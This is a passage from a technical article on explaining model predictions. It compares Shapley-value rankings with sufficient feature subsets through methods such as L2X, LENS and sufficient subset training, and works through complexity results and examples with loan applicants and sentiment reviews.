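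Computing the mutual information directly is too hard, so L2X trains two networks together. A selector gives each feature a weight, and a predictor is trained to reproduce the original model's output from the selected features alone, with the others set to zero. Training maximises the average of log q(Y | x_S), where q(Y | x_S) is the probability the predictor gives to the original model's output Y based on the selected features x_S. Up to an additive constant, this average is a lower bound on the mutual information.

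L2X trains its selector with gradients, which can't handle the all-or-nothing choice of a set, so during training it replaces that choice with a random, smooth approximation. After training, one pass through the selector gives the weights for a case, and the k features with the largest weights form the explanation. KernelSHAP and LIME instead need thousands of runs of the original model for each case.

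L2X optimizes its choice of k features on average over the data and doesn't check that they are sufficient in a given case. Camburu considers the fixed length a major limitation. For example, L2X couldn't give the first loan applicant the shortest explanation, {I}, with k = 2, or give the second applicant a sufficient subset with k = 1.

*INVASE* (Yoon, Jordon and van der Schaar, 2019) lets the length vary from case to case instead of fixing k. It subtracts a penalty λ × |S| from the training objective, so an extra feature raises the objective only if it improves the prediction term by more than λ. The user still influences the length indirectly by choosing λ.

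Training the selector and predictor together creates a serious problem, because the selector can encode the answer in its choice of features. *Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) demonstrated this on handwritten digits by having L2X select a single pixel per image. The predictor still identified the digit 96% of the time, although one pixel can't show which digit an image contains. The selector, which processes the whole image, had encoded the digit in the pixel's position, so that a pixel in the top left corner, for example, might mean "seven".

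Joint training can also lead the selector to omit features that determine which other features matter. Jethani and colleagues give the example of troponin, a blood marker of heart injury. Heart imaging may be the best guide to a patient's risk when troponin is abnormal, and a chest X-ray may be when it is normal. The selector can use troponin to choose which image to show and then omit troponin itself, because the choice reveals whether troponin was abnormal. Jethani and colleagues prove that the training objective favours such omissions for tree-structured processes of this kind.

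They solve this by training the predictor on random selections of features, keeping each feature with a probability of one half. The choice of features then carries no information about the answer, so the predictor can't learn a code. Their tools EVAL-X and REAL-X both use such a predictor, EVAL-X to test explanations from other methods and REAL-X to train a new selector.

### Checking every set

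Watson and colleagues put completeness ahead of speed. Their algorithm, LENS (Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency), looks for every set that is τ-minimal, meaning that its probability of sufficiency is at least τ and no set that the user would prefer also reaches τ. Usually the preference is for subsets: {I} is preferable to {I, S}. The user can also take into account how costly it would be to change the features. The algorithm has four steps:

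1. Draw a sample of cases from the chosen distribution.
2. Order the candidate sets so that preferred ones come first.
3. Go through the list, skipping any set that contains one already accepted. For the rest, estimate the probability of sufficiency as the share of matching cases that get the same prediction, and accept the set if this reaches τ.
4. Calculate what share of all cases with this prediction the accepted sets cover.

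For the first loan applicant with τ = 1, LENS accepts {I} and {S, D}. Income alone covers four of the five approved combinations, and the two sets together cover all five. The fraction that the sets cover together is the cumulative probability of necessity, which shows whether the list leaves out other ways to reach the same outcome.

If the probabilities are exact, LENS returns all the τ-minimal sets and no others. If it has to estimate them, it can use a statistical test in step 3. Watson and colleagues prove that it then finds more of the τ-minimal sets than any other method with the same rate of false acceptances. On the 100 credit applicants where Anchors sometimes missed the threshold, every set from LENS met it. Their results comparing LENS with SHAP at lengths from 1 to 9 come later.

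An exhaustive search for the best k-subset has to check every set of k features. A model with 20 features has 20 sets of size 1, 190 of size 2 and 1,140 of size 3. The number peaks at 184,756 for k = 10, and the total over all sizes is more than a million. With 61 features, as in one of the credit datasets in the previous section, there are 521,855 sets of four and about 90 billion sets of ten. Exhaustive search is therefore realistic for the four reasons a lender might give, but not for much longer explanations.

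Watson and colleagues consider this less of a drawback than it seems because they favour short explanations anyway. They recommend grouping low-level inputs before searching. For a spam filter, they treated parts of an email, such as the sender's address and the subject line, as 10 features, which leaves only 1,023 non-empty sets and makes the search feasible. However, the explanation can no longer single out a word in the subject line.

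### How hard the smallest set is to find

For some models, a search can find a smallest sufficient subset without checking every set. In *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020) prove that such a subset is easy to find for a linear threshold model, which adds up points and compares the total with a cut-off. For each feature, the search calculates how many points the applicant could lose if that feature's value were unknown. It then keeps features one at a time, starting with the largest possible loss, until even the worst values for the rest can't bring the total below the cut-off.

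For example, suppose high income is worth 4 points, high savings 3, a clean record 2 and a steady job 1, and approval requires 7 points. An applicant with all four needs only income and savings to be approved. Income, a clean record and a steady job also add up to 7, and no two of them are enough, so they form a minimal set that isn't the smallest.

Other models are harder, and how hard depends on the task. *Additive Models Explained* and *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* distinguish three tasks: finding a sufficient subset within a size limit, checking whether a given set is sufficient, and counting what share of the possible values for the other features preserve the prediction. The table shows results for the first task. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (2026) credits Barceló and colleagues with the decision-tree result and Wäldchen and colleagues, who first studied the complexity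 of the probabilistic version in 2021, with the one for logical formulas. The three results for neural networks come from Bassan, Eliav and Gur, who extended earlier proofs for binary inputs to other kinds of input and added the baseline case.

| Model | Form of sufficiency | Finding a smallest subset |
|---|---|---|
| Linear threshold model | Logical | Fast |
| Decision tree | Logical | NP-hard |
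| Logical formula (an "and" of "or" clauses) | Probabilistic | NPᴾᴾ-hard |
| Neural network | Baseline | NP-complete |
| Neural network | Logical | Σ₂ᴾ-complete |
| Neural network | Probabilistic | NPᴾᴾ-hard |

The labels reflect how hard it is to check a candidate. For NP-complete problems, each check is quick (the baseline test takes one run of the network), and the difficulty comes from the number of candidates. For Σ₂ᴾ-complete problems, the check itself is hard, because we have to confirm that no combination of values for the other features changes the prediction. For NPᴾᴾ-hard problems, the check involves something like counting the combinations that do. Computer scientists widely believe that these last two classes are harder than NP.

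For decision trees, only finding the smallest sufficient set is hard. Checking whether a set is sufficient just requires looking for a branch that fits the kept features and ends in a different prediction, so deletion quickly finds a minimal subset. For neural networks, even a single logical check is hard, so researchers have mostly computed abductive explanations for small networks and simpler models.

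Finding a nearly smallest set is also hard in general. Bassan, Eliav and Gur prove that, for neural networks with n input features, guaranteeing a logically sufficient subset within a factor of n^(1/2 − ε) of the smallest size is Σ₂ᴾ-hard for any ε above 0. For the baseline and probabilistic forms, guaranteeing even a factor of n^(1 − ε) is NP-hard. That guarantee would be very weak, since the set of all features is always within a factor of n. These are worst-case results, so a search may still find a nearly smallest set for a particular network, but no efficient method can guarantee one for every network.

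### Networks that output their own sufficient subset

Bassan, Eliav and Gur respond to this difficulty by changing the model. In their approach, sufficient subset training (SST), a network produces its prediction together with a number between 0 and 1 for each feature. The features with numbers of at least 0.5 form the explanation. During training, each input goes through the network twice, the second time with only those features kept. The training minimises

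prediction error + λ × (error in reproducing the first prediction on the second pass) + ξ × (size of the explanation).

Without the last term, the network could select every feature. A larger ξ gives shorter explanations that are less often sufficient. How the missing features are filled in on the second pass determines which form of sufficiency the network learns. Fixed values give baseline sufficiency, random draws give probabilistic sufficiency, and the most damaging nearby values that an attack can find give robust sufficiency.

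The researchers compared SST with Anchors and SIS, which they applied to ordinary networks. They tested sufficiency in images with an attack that changed the pixels outside the subset by up to 0.12, and in text by replacing the words outside the subset with a blank marker.

| Task | Method | Share of input kept | Share of sets that held |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | Anchors | 9.0% | 97.5% |
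| | SIS | 2.4% | 98.1% |
| | SST | 1.4% | 99.3% |
| Photographs (ImageNet) | Anchors | 20.3% | 88.9% |
| | SIS | 0.15% | 77.3% |
| | SST | 0.46% | 80.9% |
| Film reviews | Anchors | 1.1% | 39.6% |
| | SIS | 22.6% | 97.9% |
| | SST | 29.0% | 98.1% |
| Does one sentence follow from another? | Anchors | 10.0% | 40.2% |
| | SIS | 12.7% | 49.3% |
| | SST | 39.0% | 95.9% |

SST's clearest advantage is speed. It explained a photograph in about a ten-thousandth of a second, while Anchors took two minutes on average and SIS took more than four. SST's sets were both smaller and more reliable than the other methods' sets only for the digits. For photographs, Anchors' much larger sets were more reliable, and for film reviews, SIS did almost as well as SST with fewer words. SST did far better than either method on pairs of sentences, but it kept 39% of the words.

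The tiny sets for images are less impressive than they look. SST kept about 11 of a digit's 784 pixels, but the attack could change the others only slightly, so most of the digit remained visible. When the researchers trained SST to give the same prediction with the other pixels set to zero, it kept 24% of the image. Because the same network selects the features and makes the prediction, the coding problem that Jethani and colleagues found could also arise here.

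Accuracy fell by 4.7 percentage points on ImageNet and by less than 1 point on the text tasks, and it rose slightly for the digits. Training took about twice as much computation as usual, and more with the attack. SST can't explain a model that is already in use. A lender would have to train a new network, and the explanations would describe that network's decisions, not the old one's.

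## When must the two pick the same features, and what drives them apart?

We can compute Shapley values and probabilistically sufficient subsets from the same value function, v(S), which is the model's average output when the features in S are fixed and the missing features are drawn at random. Watson and colleagues prove that, for a yes-or-no prediction, v(S) is the probability that S is sufficient. If the explained outcome is coded as 1, each draw gives 1 when the prediction stays the same and 0 when it changes, so the average is the share of draws that preserve the prediction. For a refused applicant, refusal must therefore be coded as 1, because otherwise v(S) is the probability that the decision changes. The result holds for marginal, conditional and baseline versions of v, as long as both explanations use the same version.

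A Shapley value is therefore the average amount a feature adds to the probability of sufficiency. For the loan applicant with high income, high savings and a clean record, income's score of 5/24 means that learning the income raises the probability of approval by about 21 percentage points, averaged over all orders. A sufficient subset is a single coalition that we choose for its own v, regardless of what its members would add to other coalitions. Watson and colleagues consider the subset more informative because it leaves out coalitions that are insufficient or larger than necessary.

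### When the top scores form the best set

The two approaches must agree if v is additive, which means that each feature i adds a fixed amount aᵢ whatever else we know:

v(S) = v(∅) + sum of aᵢ over the features in S

The proof has three steps:

1. Feature i adds aᵢ to every coalition, so its average addition is also aᵢ, and φᵢ = aᵢ.
2. The value of any set is therefore v(∅) plus the Shapley values of its members.
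3. Suppose a set of k features includes one feature and leaves out another with a higher score. Swapping them raises v, so the set wasn't the best of its size. The best k-subset must consist of the k features with the highest signed scores.

If features tie for last place in the top-k set, we can choose any of them. The sufficiency gap g(k), which is v of the best k-subset minus v of the top-k set, is therefore 0 for every k. To find the smallest set whose v reaches some threshold, we can add features in descending order of score until v reaches it.

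For a linear model, v is additive if we fill in missing features from a baseline or with marginal draws. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks with a Polynomial Time Algorithm for Shapley Values* (2019) proves that four other attribution methods, including integrated gradients (described below), also give exact Shapley values for a linear model when the baseline is all zeros.

With conditional draws, v may not be additive even if the model is. For the earlier lender that looks only at income, high income alone raises v from 0.5 to 1, and high savings alone raise it from 0.5 to 0.8. Together they raise it only to 1, because savings affect v only as evidence about income.

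A cut-off also removes additivity. In the earlier points system, income is worth 4 points, savings 3, a clean record 2 and a steady job 1, and approval requires 7. If all combinations are equally common, v is 5/16 with nothing known, 10/16 with income, 8/16 with savings and 1 with both. Adding the separate effects of income and savings to the initial 5/16 would give only 13/16. The cut-off also makes Shapley values harder to compute. *Additive Models Explained* shows that when each feature has a short list of possible values, they are fast to compute for the total but #P-complete for the yes-or-no decision, about as hard as counting all the solutions to a difficult puzzle.

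The Shapley ranking still picks the best set of every size in this points system, because agreement doesn't require additivity. The two methods agree whenever the features can be ranked so that a higher-ranked one adds at least as much as a lower-ranked one to any coalition that contains neither. The Shapley values then follow the same ranking, and the swap in step 3 still never lowers v. The first loan applicant also meets this condition, because income adds at least as much as savings or the clean record to every such coalition, and the latter two are interchangeable.

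For that applicant, the top two features could be income and savings, which form a best pair but not a minimal sufficient subset. The top k features by Shapley score can therefore match the best k-subset and still include a feature that an abductive explanation would leave out.

### Signed and absolute scores

The proof depends on ranking features by signed score. Suppose an additive model predicts a credit score, and relative to the average, income adds 30 points, savings add 10 and a missed payment subtracts 20. Ranking by signed score puts income and savings first, which together add 40 points. Ranking by absolute value, as SHAP's waterfall plot does, puts income and the missed payment first, which together add only 10. This leaves a gap of 30 points at k = 2, even though v is additive. The two rankings are the same if no score is negative.

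Whether the signed ranking is better depends on the aim. The applicant's actual score is 20 points above average, so income and savings overshoot it by 20, while income and the missed payment fall short by only 10. *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (2024) defines a set as sufficient if its expected output is within a chosen distance ε of the prediction. By that definition, the absolute ranking gives the better pair here. Neither ranking always finds the closest set, because the scores of the omitted features can offset each other. For a yes-or-no prediction coded as 1, the set with the highest v is also the closest, because v can't exceed 1.

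### Redundancy and synergy in a film review

*The Struggles and Subjectivity of Feature-Based Explanations* (Camburu, Giunchiglia and colleagues, 2020) uses simple rule-based models to show how the two explanations differ. We know how these models work, so any disagreement must come from the explanations. The models rate the sentiment of a review from −1 to 1, and a missing word counts as neutral.

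Their first model returns 0.9 if a review contains "very good". Otherwise it returns 0.7 if the review contains "nice", 0.6 if it contains "good" but not "nice", and 0 if it contains neither. For "The movie was good", both explanations pick "good". For "The movie was good, it was actually nice", the model returns 0.7. "Nice" alone is sufficient for that score, but the Shapley values are 0.4 for "nice" and 0.3 for "good", because the model would return 0.6 for "good" without "nice".

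The sentence "The movie was nice, in fact, it was very good" scores 0.9. Three words matter, and each row below shows how much each one contributes when they are added in a given order.

| Order of arrival | "good" adds | "nice" adds | "very" adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| good, nice, very | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| good, very, nice | 0.6 | 0 | 0.3 |
| nice, good, very | 0 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| nice, very, good | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0 |
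| very, good, nice | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| very, nice, good | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0 |
| Average | 0.417 | 0.367 | 0.117 |

The only minimal sufficient subset is {good, very}. It excludes "nice", even though the Shapley value of "nice" is about three times that of "very". The two words with the highest Shapley values, "good" and "nice", together produce a rating of only 0.7, so the sufficiency gap is 0.2. "Good" has the highest Shapley value, but it produces a rating of 0.6 on its own, while "nice" produces 0.7.

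Splitting v into interactions, as Štrumbelj and Kononenko did, explains this result. "Good" and "nice" overlap, with an interaction of −0.6, while "good" and "very" reinforce each other, with an interaction of +0.3. *InstaSHAP* (2025) calls these redundant and synergistic interactions. The Shapley value divides each interaction equally among its words, so "very" gets only half of its 0.3 interaction with "good", and the interaction of −0.1 among all three words lowers its score a little further. "Nice" keeps a high score because it adds value in coalitions that lack "very good", even though the review contains that phrase.

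Redundancy can also come from the data. In *MinShap*, Zheng and Raskutti (2026) consider a chain in which X₁ influences X₂, X₂ influences X₃, and X₃ influences the outcome. Once we know X₃, the other two features don't help us predict the outcome. But their Shapley values across the whole dataset are 2/6 for X₁ and 5/6 for X₂, compared with 11/6 for X₃. They propose replacing the average of a feature's contributions with the minimum, which is 0 for X₁ and X₂.

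The minimum correctly identifies redundant features only if a feature that adds nothing to one coalition also adds nothing to any larger one. Synergy breaks this condition. In the film review, "very" adds nothing by itself but adds 0.3 after "good". All three words have a minimum of 0 in the table, so all three would count as redundant, even though deleting either "very" or "good" lowers the rating from 0.9 to 0.7.

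### Cancellation in a beer review

Another of Camburu and colleagues' models adds up ratings for a beer's appearance, smell and taste, and caps the total at 1. It scores "The beer has an amazing appearance, a good smell, a bad taste" at 1, because the amazing appearance is worth 1, the good smell 0.6 and the bad taste −0.6.

The minimal sufficient subset is {amazing, appearance}. Smell and taste don't appear in it because they offset each other, so a reader wouldn't learn that the reviewer disliked the taste. They can be left out only because missing words are neutral under the baseline test. Under the logical test, the missing words could describe a horrible taste, so the explanation would have to include all three aspects.

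The Shapley explanation does include smell and taste, but doesn't show that they cancel out. Camburu and colleagues give scores of 0.52 for "amazing", 0.40 for "good", −0.23 for "bad", 0.15 for "smell", 0.12 for "appearance" and 0.03 for "taste". A reader might conclude that taste affects the model's output much less than smell does, although the model treats smell, appearance and taste alike.

Treating each phrase as a single feature makes the explanation clearer. Appearance gets 0.9, smell 0.5 and taste −0.4. The smell and taste scores still don't cancel, because the total is capped at 1. Once the appearance is known, the good smell can't raise the total above 1. If the smell is known too, the bad taste only lowers the uncapped total from 1.6 to 1, so the capped total stays the same.

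### Several sufficient sets

A third model rates only taste. If several positive words describe the taste, it uses the strongest. "Tastes good, refreshing" gets 0.6, because "good" and "refreshing" are each worth 0.6. The minimal sufficient subsets are {Tastes, good} and {Tastes, refreshing}.

"Tastes" must be present for the model to give any rating. It gets credit for the whole 0.6 in the four of six orders where it doesn't arrive first, so its Shapley value is 0.4. "Good" gets the credit only in the one order where it arrives after "Tastes" and before "refreshing", so its Shapley value is 0.1. "Refreshing" also has a value of 0.1. Camburu and colleagues point out that a reader can't tell from these equal values whether the model needs both words or either one.

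A method that returns a single sufficient subset leaves out one of the two options. So does Sufficient Input Subsets, because both contain "Tastes".

Shapley scores also depend on how the minimal sufficient sets overlap. *Shapley Revisited* (2025), which studies explanations for the answers to database queries, compares a Shapley value with a simpler average over these sets that doesn't depend on their overlap. The paper finds no conceptual reason to prefer one over the other, though the average is easier to understand and compute.

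### Artefacts of deletion

In the examples so far, v describes the model's rules reasonably well. But deleting words sometimes changes how the model processes the remaining words, and either explanation can then mislead.

A model rates the smell in "Tastes horrible, peculiar smell" at −0.3, because "peculiar" is worth −0.3. It assigns each opinion word to the nearest aspect the review mentions, so "horrible" applies to the taste. If we delete "Tastes", "horrible" applies to the smell, and the rating falls to −1. The Shapley values are −0.29 for "smell", +0.26 for "Tastes", −0.14 for "horrible" and −0.13 for "peculiar". "Tastes" gets a large positive score because it prevents a misreading that happens only when words are deleted. The minimal sufficient subset, {peculiar, smell}, reflects the model's reasoning on the full sentence much better.

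In the next case, the sufficient subsets are the misleading ones. The taste model gives "Tastes amazing. The smell is also amazing" a rating of 1, based on the first "amazing". But if we delete the first "amazing" and "smell", the second "amazing" applies to the taste. So {Tastes, second "amazing"} is another minimal sufficient subset, although the second "amazing" has no effect on the taste rating of the full review. The Shapley values distinguish the two fairly well, with 0.42 for the first "amazing" and 0.08 for the second.

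These failures result from evaluating the model on inputs unlike the original. The same can happen with neural networks. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, speculated that Shapley values could contain artefacts because they require combinations of the input and the baseline that may be very different from the training data. Searches for sufficient subsets often use such combinations too, so switching to a sufficient subset doesn't avoid the problem.

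### The largest and the smallest of several numbers

Lundberg and Lee used a story about three men to test whether Shapley values match people's intuitions. The men answer 5, 4 and 0 questions correctly, and their joint prize in dollars equals the highest score. With a baseline of 0, the first man adds $5 if he joins before the second and $1 if he joins after him, which averages $3. The second man adds $4 or nothing, for an average of $2, and the third never adds anything. The Shapley values are 3, 2 and 0, but the first man's answers alone are enough to win the $5.

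Lundberg and Lee recruited people online, told them the story and asked them to assign credit for the winnings. The most common answer among 52 people matched the Shapley values. In a second task, 30 people explained a sickness score that was 5 with only a fever or only a cough, 2 with both and 0 with neither. Lundberg and Lee reported that people's answers across the two tasks agreed much more with SHAP than with LIME or DeepLIFT, another attribution method. They argued that a good explanation should match the one given by people who understand the model.

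Camburu and colleagues object that this treats the Shapley explanation as the only correct one. They also describe the answers as unanimous, which is wrong, since the figure's caption refers only to the most common answer. They complain that the study didn't report the number of participants or their instructions. The caption does give the number, but their point about the instructions is stronger, because Lundberg and Lee describe the task in only a few sentences.

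The wording matters because asking people to assign credit for money encourages them to think about fair shares, which Shapley values were designed to provide. Someone asked whose answers were enough to win the $5 might well name only the first man. The sickness task doesn't distinguish the two approaches, because each symptom has a Shapley value of 1 and both are necessary for a score of 2, so both explanations name the same features. The study is good evidence that people often share credit as Shapley values do, but it didn't test whether they would accept a sufficient subset as an explanation.

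Shapley values and sufficient subsets pick the same inputs when a function returns the smaller of two numbers. Sundararajan and colleagues consider min(1, 3) with a baseline of 0 for both inputs. Keeping only one input leaves the other at 0, so the result is 0 instead of 1. The sufficient subset therefore contains both inputs, and each has a Shapley value of 1/2.

Their own method, integrated gradients, gives all the credit to the first input. It moves both inputs from the baseline to their actual values at a steady rate and adds up the effect of each along the way. The first input is smaller throughout, so it alone determines the output. Sundararajan and colleagues call the preference for one of these answers "somewhat subjective". Camburu and colleagues cite this as the only earlier hint they knew of that a prediction can have more than one correct explanation. But here two ways of assigning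 scores disagree, since the first input isn't sufficient under this baseline.

### What each explanation leaves out

Shapley values don't show which combinations of features are enough to produce a model's output. In the review that calls a film "good" and "nice", the two words score 0.3 and 0.4. A different model that simply adds 0.3 for "good" and 0.4 for "nice" would produce the same rating of 0.7 and the same Shapley values. But its sufficient subset would contain both words, while the original model's contains only "nice".

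People may therefore understand the scores without being able to say how the model would behave. In *Predictability and Comprehensibility in Post-Hoc XAI Methods* (2023), 15 of 22 participants who saw SHAP explanations correctly predicted the label of a sample but generally failed to predict the model's behaviour. One remedy is to report interactions as well as scores. *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* (2026) describes n-Shapley values, which include interactions among up to n features. If n is the total number of features, these values describe v completely, but the explanation is no longer short.

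A sufficient subset doesn't show what the features outside it do. For the first loan applicant, the subset {income} doesn't show that savings and the clean record can also help, while their positive Shapley values do. *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* proposes looking for a set that is also necessary, meaning that removing it brings the expected output close to the average. Removing income alone fails this test, because the other two features still guarantee approval. Removing income and savings leaves only the clean record, and v falls to 3/4, close to the average of 5/8. A search for a pair that does well on both criteria would therefore choose income and either savings or the clean record.

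Camburu suggests using both kinds of explanation together. For the film described as "good" and "nice", the sufficient subset shows that "nice" is enough, and the Shapley values show that "good" also affects the model's prediction when "nice" is absent. In the beer review, "bad" has a negative score but is not in the sufficient subset, which suggests that something offsets the bad taste.

Even together, Shapley values and a sufficient subset may not show whether one word can replace another. In "Tastes good, refreshing", "good" and "refreshing" have equal Shapley values, and {Tastes, good} is a minimal sufficient subset. Another model could match on both counts while rating "Tastes" alone at 0.4, "refreshing" alone at 0.2, "good" alone at 0, "good, refreshing" at 0.2, "Tastes refreshing" at 0.4, and both "Tastes good" and the full review at 0.6. In that model, replacing "good" with "refreshing"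 in "Tastes good" would lower the rating from 0.6 to 0.4.

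## Why can the difference grow as the explanation gets longer?

The sufficiency gap from the previous section shows how much value we lose at each length by following the Shapley ranking:

g(k) = v(best k-subset) − v(top-k set)

A gap of 0.2 means that some other set of k features gives an expected model output 0.2 higher than the top-k set does. Features are ranked here by signed score, as in the proof for additive models. A second measure, overlap, is the number of features the two sets share, divided by k. It reflects how many features differ between the sets, but not how much those differences affect the expected output.

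The gap can't be negative, because the top-k set is one of the candidates for the best k-subset. The gap is 0 when k = 0 and when k equals n, the number of features, because there is only one subset of each of those sizes. So if the gap grows with k, it must later shrink back to 0.

If adding a feature never lowers v, the gap at each length also has a limit. No set is worth more than the full set N, so g(k) is at most v(N) − v(top-k set), and this limit never rises as k grows. Within the limit, the gap grows whenever the best value increases by more than the next feature in the Shapley ranking adds.

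This happens with the earlier film review. At k = 1, the Shapley ranking picks "good" instead of "nice", so the overlap is 0 and the gap is 0.1. At k = 2, it picks "good" and "nice" instead of "very" and "good". The overlap rises to 1/2, but the gap doubles to 0.2. At k = 3, the overlap is 1 and the gap is 0.

### Redundant features crowd the top of the list

Suppose a lender's model gives applicants a score from 0 to 1, and we fill in missing features from a baseline applicant who scores 0. Reports from three credit agencies, A1, A2 and A3, contain the same favorable information. The first one included adds 0.45, and the other two then add nothing. High savings (B), a clean record (C) and a steady job (D) add 0.14 each, and a long tenancy (E) adds 0.13. An applicant with all seven features scores 1.

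The three reports share their 0.45 equally, so each has a Shapley value of 0.15. Each other feature's Shapley value is the amount it adds. SHAP therefore ranks all three reports first, although the second and third add nothing once we have the first.

| k | Top-k set | Its v | A best k-subset | Its v | g(k) | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A1 | 0.45 | A1 | 0.45 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | A1, A2 | 0.45 | A1, B | 0.59 | 0.14 | 1/2 |
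| 3 | A1, A2, A3 | 0.45 | A1, B, C | 0.73 | 0.28 | 1/3 |
| 4 | A1, A2, A3, B | 0.59 | A1, B, C, D | 0.87 | 0.28 | 1/2 |
| 5 | A1, A2, A3, B, C | 0.73 | A1, B, C, D, E | 1.00 | 0.27 | 3/5 |
| 6 | All except E | 0.87 | All except A3 | 1.00 | 0.13 | 5/6 |
| 7 | All | 1.00 | All | 1.00 | 0 | 1 |

The gap grows while the Shapley list is adding redundant reports. At k = 4 both sets gain 0.14, so the gap stays the same. From k = 6 the best set gains nothing more, and the Shapley list catches up.

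Instead of fixing the length, we can fix a minimum value, as some of the selection methods listed by Covert and colleagues do, and count the features each explanation needs to reach it. With a cut-off of τ = 0.95, five features are enough, but adding them in Shapley order takes all seven. For any cut-off above 0.45, the Shapley order needs exactly two extra features, one for each redundant report, so by this measure the disagreement doesn't grow beyond that point.

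Redundancy can make the gap grow, but it does not always do so. The growth in g(k) here also depends on a difference of only 0.01 between the Shapley values of the reports and those of B, C and D. If B, C and D add 0.16 each and E adds 0.07, the reports fall to fourth, fifth and sixth place, and the gaps for k = 1 to 7 are 0.29, 0.29, 0.29, 0, 0.07, 0.07 and 0. The reports are as redundant as before, but the gap is now largest at the start because the most useful single feature, a report, is ranked only fourth.

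Much of the theory about such gaps comes from research on choosing training data, where the players are training examples instead of features and v(S) is usually the accuracy of a model trained on the examples in S. "Data Shapley" gives each example its Shapley value in this game. The theorems below concern v itself, so they also apply to features, though the experimental results may not.

*A Unified Framework for Task-Driven Data Quality Management* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2021) gives a small example of crowding. Its training set had nine positive examples and six negative ones, and four of the negatives were near-copies of the other two. The negative examples were scarcer and got the highest Shapley values. The top six examples were therefore all negative, and a model trained only on them couldn't learn to tell the two classes apart.

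Tian, Fan and colleagues (2026) explain in *Is Data Shapley Not Better than Random in Data Selection?* that each example helps the model with certain cases, but its Shapley value doesn't show which ones. Two examples with equal scores are worth having together only if they help with different cases. To address this, they compute each example's Shapley value separately for each test case and give less credit for cases that the selected examples already cover. Averaging the separate values wouldn't help because, by additivity, the average is the ordinary Shapley value.

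### The same scores can hide different best sets

The previous section gave two models with the same Shapley values but different sufficient subsets. The best k-subset can also differ between models with the same Shapley values, so no method based only on these values can always find it. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2024) show this in *Rethinking Data Shapley for Data Selection Tasks* with three sources of training data. In one version, each source covers a different third of the test cases. In the other, sources 1 and 2 both cover the same two thirds, and source 3 covers the rest. All three sources have a Shapley value of 1/3 in both versions. Every pair covers two thirds of the cases in the first version, but in the second, sources 1 and 3 cover all of them while sources 1 and 2 cover only two thirds.

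The difference can grow because there are far more coalitions than scores. With seven features, v assigns values to 127 non-empty coalitions, and the Shapley formula reduces these to seven scores. Wang and colleagues prove that for any list of scores and any two coalitions, two versions of v can produce those scores but rank the coalitions in opposite orders. In the worst case, a method that uses only the Shapley scores can therefore do no better than guessing which coalition is worth more.

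This worst case allows v to be any function, and many models are more regular. The same paper proves that the top-k set is best at every length if v is an increasing function of an additive total, a special case of the ranking condition in the previous section. It also shows that the two methods agree at a single length k if k of the features are good and the rest are bad, meaning that replacing a bad feature with a good one never lowers v. The good features then form a best k-subset, and the Shapley values rank them first. The methods may still disagree at shorter and longer lengths, because the condition doesn't compare the good features with one another or the bad ones with one another.

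### Features that work only together

The gap can also come from features that have no effect unless they occur together. Suppose another lender's model adds 0.6 only if the applicant's identity (A), address (B) and bank account (C) are all verified. High savings (D) and a steady job (E) add 0.15 each, and a long tenancy (F) adds 0.10.

A, B and C share the 0.6 equally, so each has a Shapley value of 0.2 and they rank first. At k = 1, the top feature is worth nothing without the other two, while high savings alone are worth 0.15. At k = 2, the top pair is worth nothing, while savings and a job are worth 0.30. At k = 3, the top-k set contains A, B and C and is worth 0.6, more than any other set of three. The ranking then adds D, E and F in the best possible order, so the gaps for k = 1 to 6 are 0.15, 0.30, 0, 0, 0 and 0.

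The two methods therefore disagree only for the shortest explanations. They disagree there because a Shapley value averages a feature's contributions to coalitions of every size, weighting each size equally, whatever k we choose. Checking the applicant's identity contributes 0.6 when it comes after both the address and the bank account, which happens in a third of all orders. Those contributions give it a high score, but an explanation with one or two features can't include all three checks.

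### No single list is best at every length

A ranking builds each explanation by adding one feature to the previous one, but the best subset of k features doesn't always contain the best subset of k − 1. In the film review, the best single word is "nice", but the best pair is "very" and "good", so any ranking that is right at k = 1 is wrong at k = 2. Wang and colleagues (2021) prove that no ranking method can avoid this problem for every v with three or more players, so some of the gap may come from using a ranking at all rather than from Shapley values.

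We can separate the two causes by comparing the Shapley list with the best possible list. *Unifying and Optimizing Data Values for Selection via Sequential Decision-Making* (Chi, Wu and colleagues, 2025) defines the best list as the one with the highest average v over all lengths. Dynamic programming finds this list by working backwards from the full set, computing the best next choice from every smaller set. This avoids checking every order but still requires v for every coalition.

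For the film review, the best list is "good", "very", "nice", with an average rating of 0.80. The Shapley list averages 0.73. The best list has a gap of 0.1 at k = 1 but none at k = 2. The Shapley ranking therefore causes the gap of 0.2 at k = 2, whereas the gap at k = 1 is unavoidable for any list that has the best pair at k = 2.

In the identity-check example, the Shapley list has the highest average of any list. Starting with savings would remove the gap at k = 1 but create one at k = 3, where only two of the three checks would fit. In the example with three agency reports, by contrast, the whole gap comes from the Shapley ranking, because the best subsets can form a single list that starts with one report and continues with B, C, D and E.

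### How large the gap can get

Redundancy can make the top-k set worth a tiny fraction of the best k-subset. Suppose there are m groups of m identical features. The first feature we learn from a group adds about 1/m, and the rest add nothing. If the groups differ slightly in value, the Shapley ranking lists every feature in the most valuable group before any from the next. At k = m, the top-k set covers one group and is worth about 1/m, while a set with one feature from each group is worth 1.

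With m = 10, there are 100 features. The gap grows from about 0 at k = 1 to 0.9 at k = 10, is still 0.8 at k = 20, and doesn't reach 0 until k = 91, when the list first includes a feature from the last group. We can make m as large as we like, so no fixed fraction of the best value is guaranteed.

A guarantee is possible if we limit the redundancy. Chi and colleagues consider functions v that are 0 for the empty set, never fall when we add a feature, and are submodular, meaning that a feature never adds more to a larger coalition than to a smaller one inside it. For each feature, we divide what it adds to all the others by what it is worth alone. The curvature c is 1 minus the smallest of these ratios. It is 0 if v is additive and 1 if some feature adds nothing to all the others.

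Chi and colleagues prove that the top-k set is worth at least (1 − c)² times the best k-subset. We can see why in three steps:

1. With diminishing returns, everything a feature adds lies between 1 − c times its stand-alone value and the whole of that value. Its Shapley value, an average of those additions, lies in the same range.
2. The top-k set is therefore worth at least 1 − c times the sum of its members' Shapley values.
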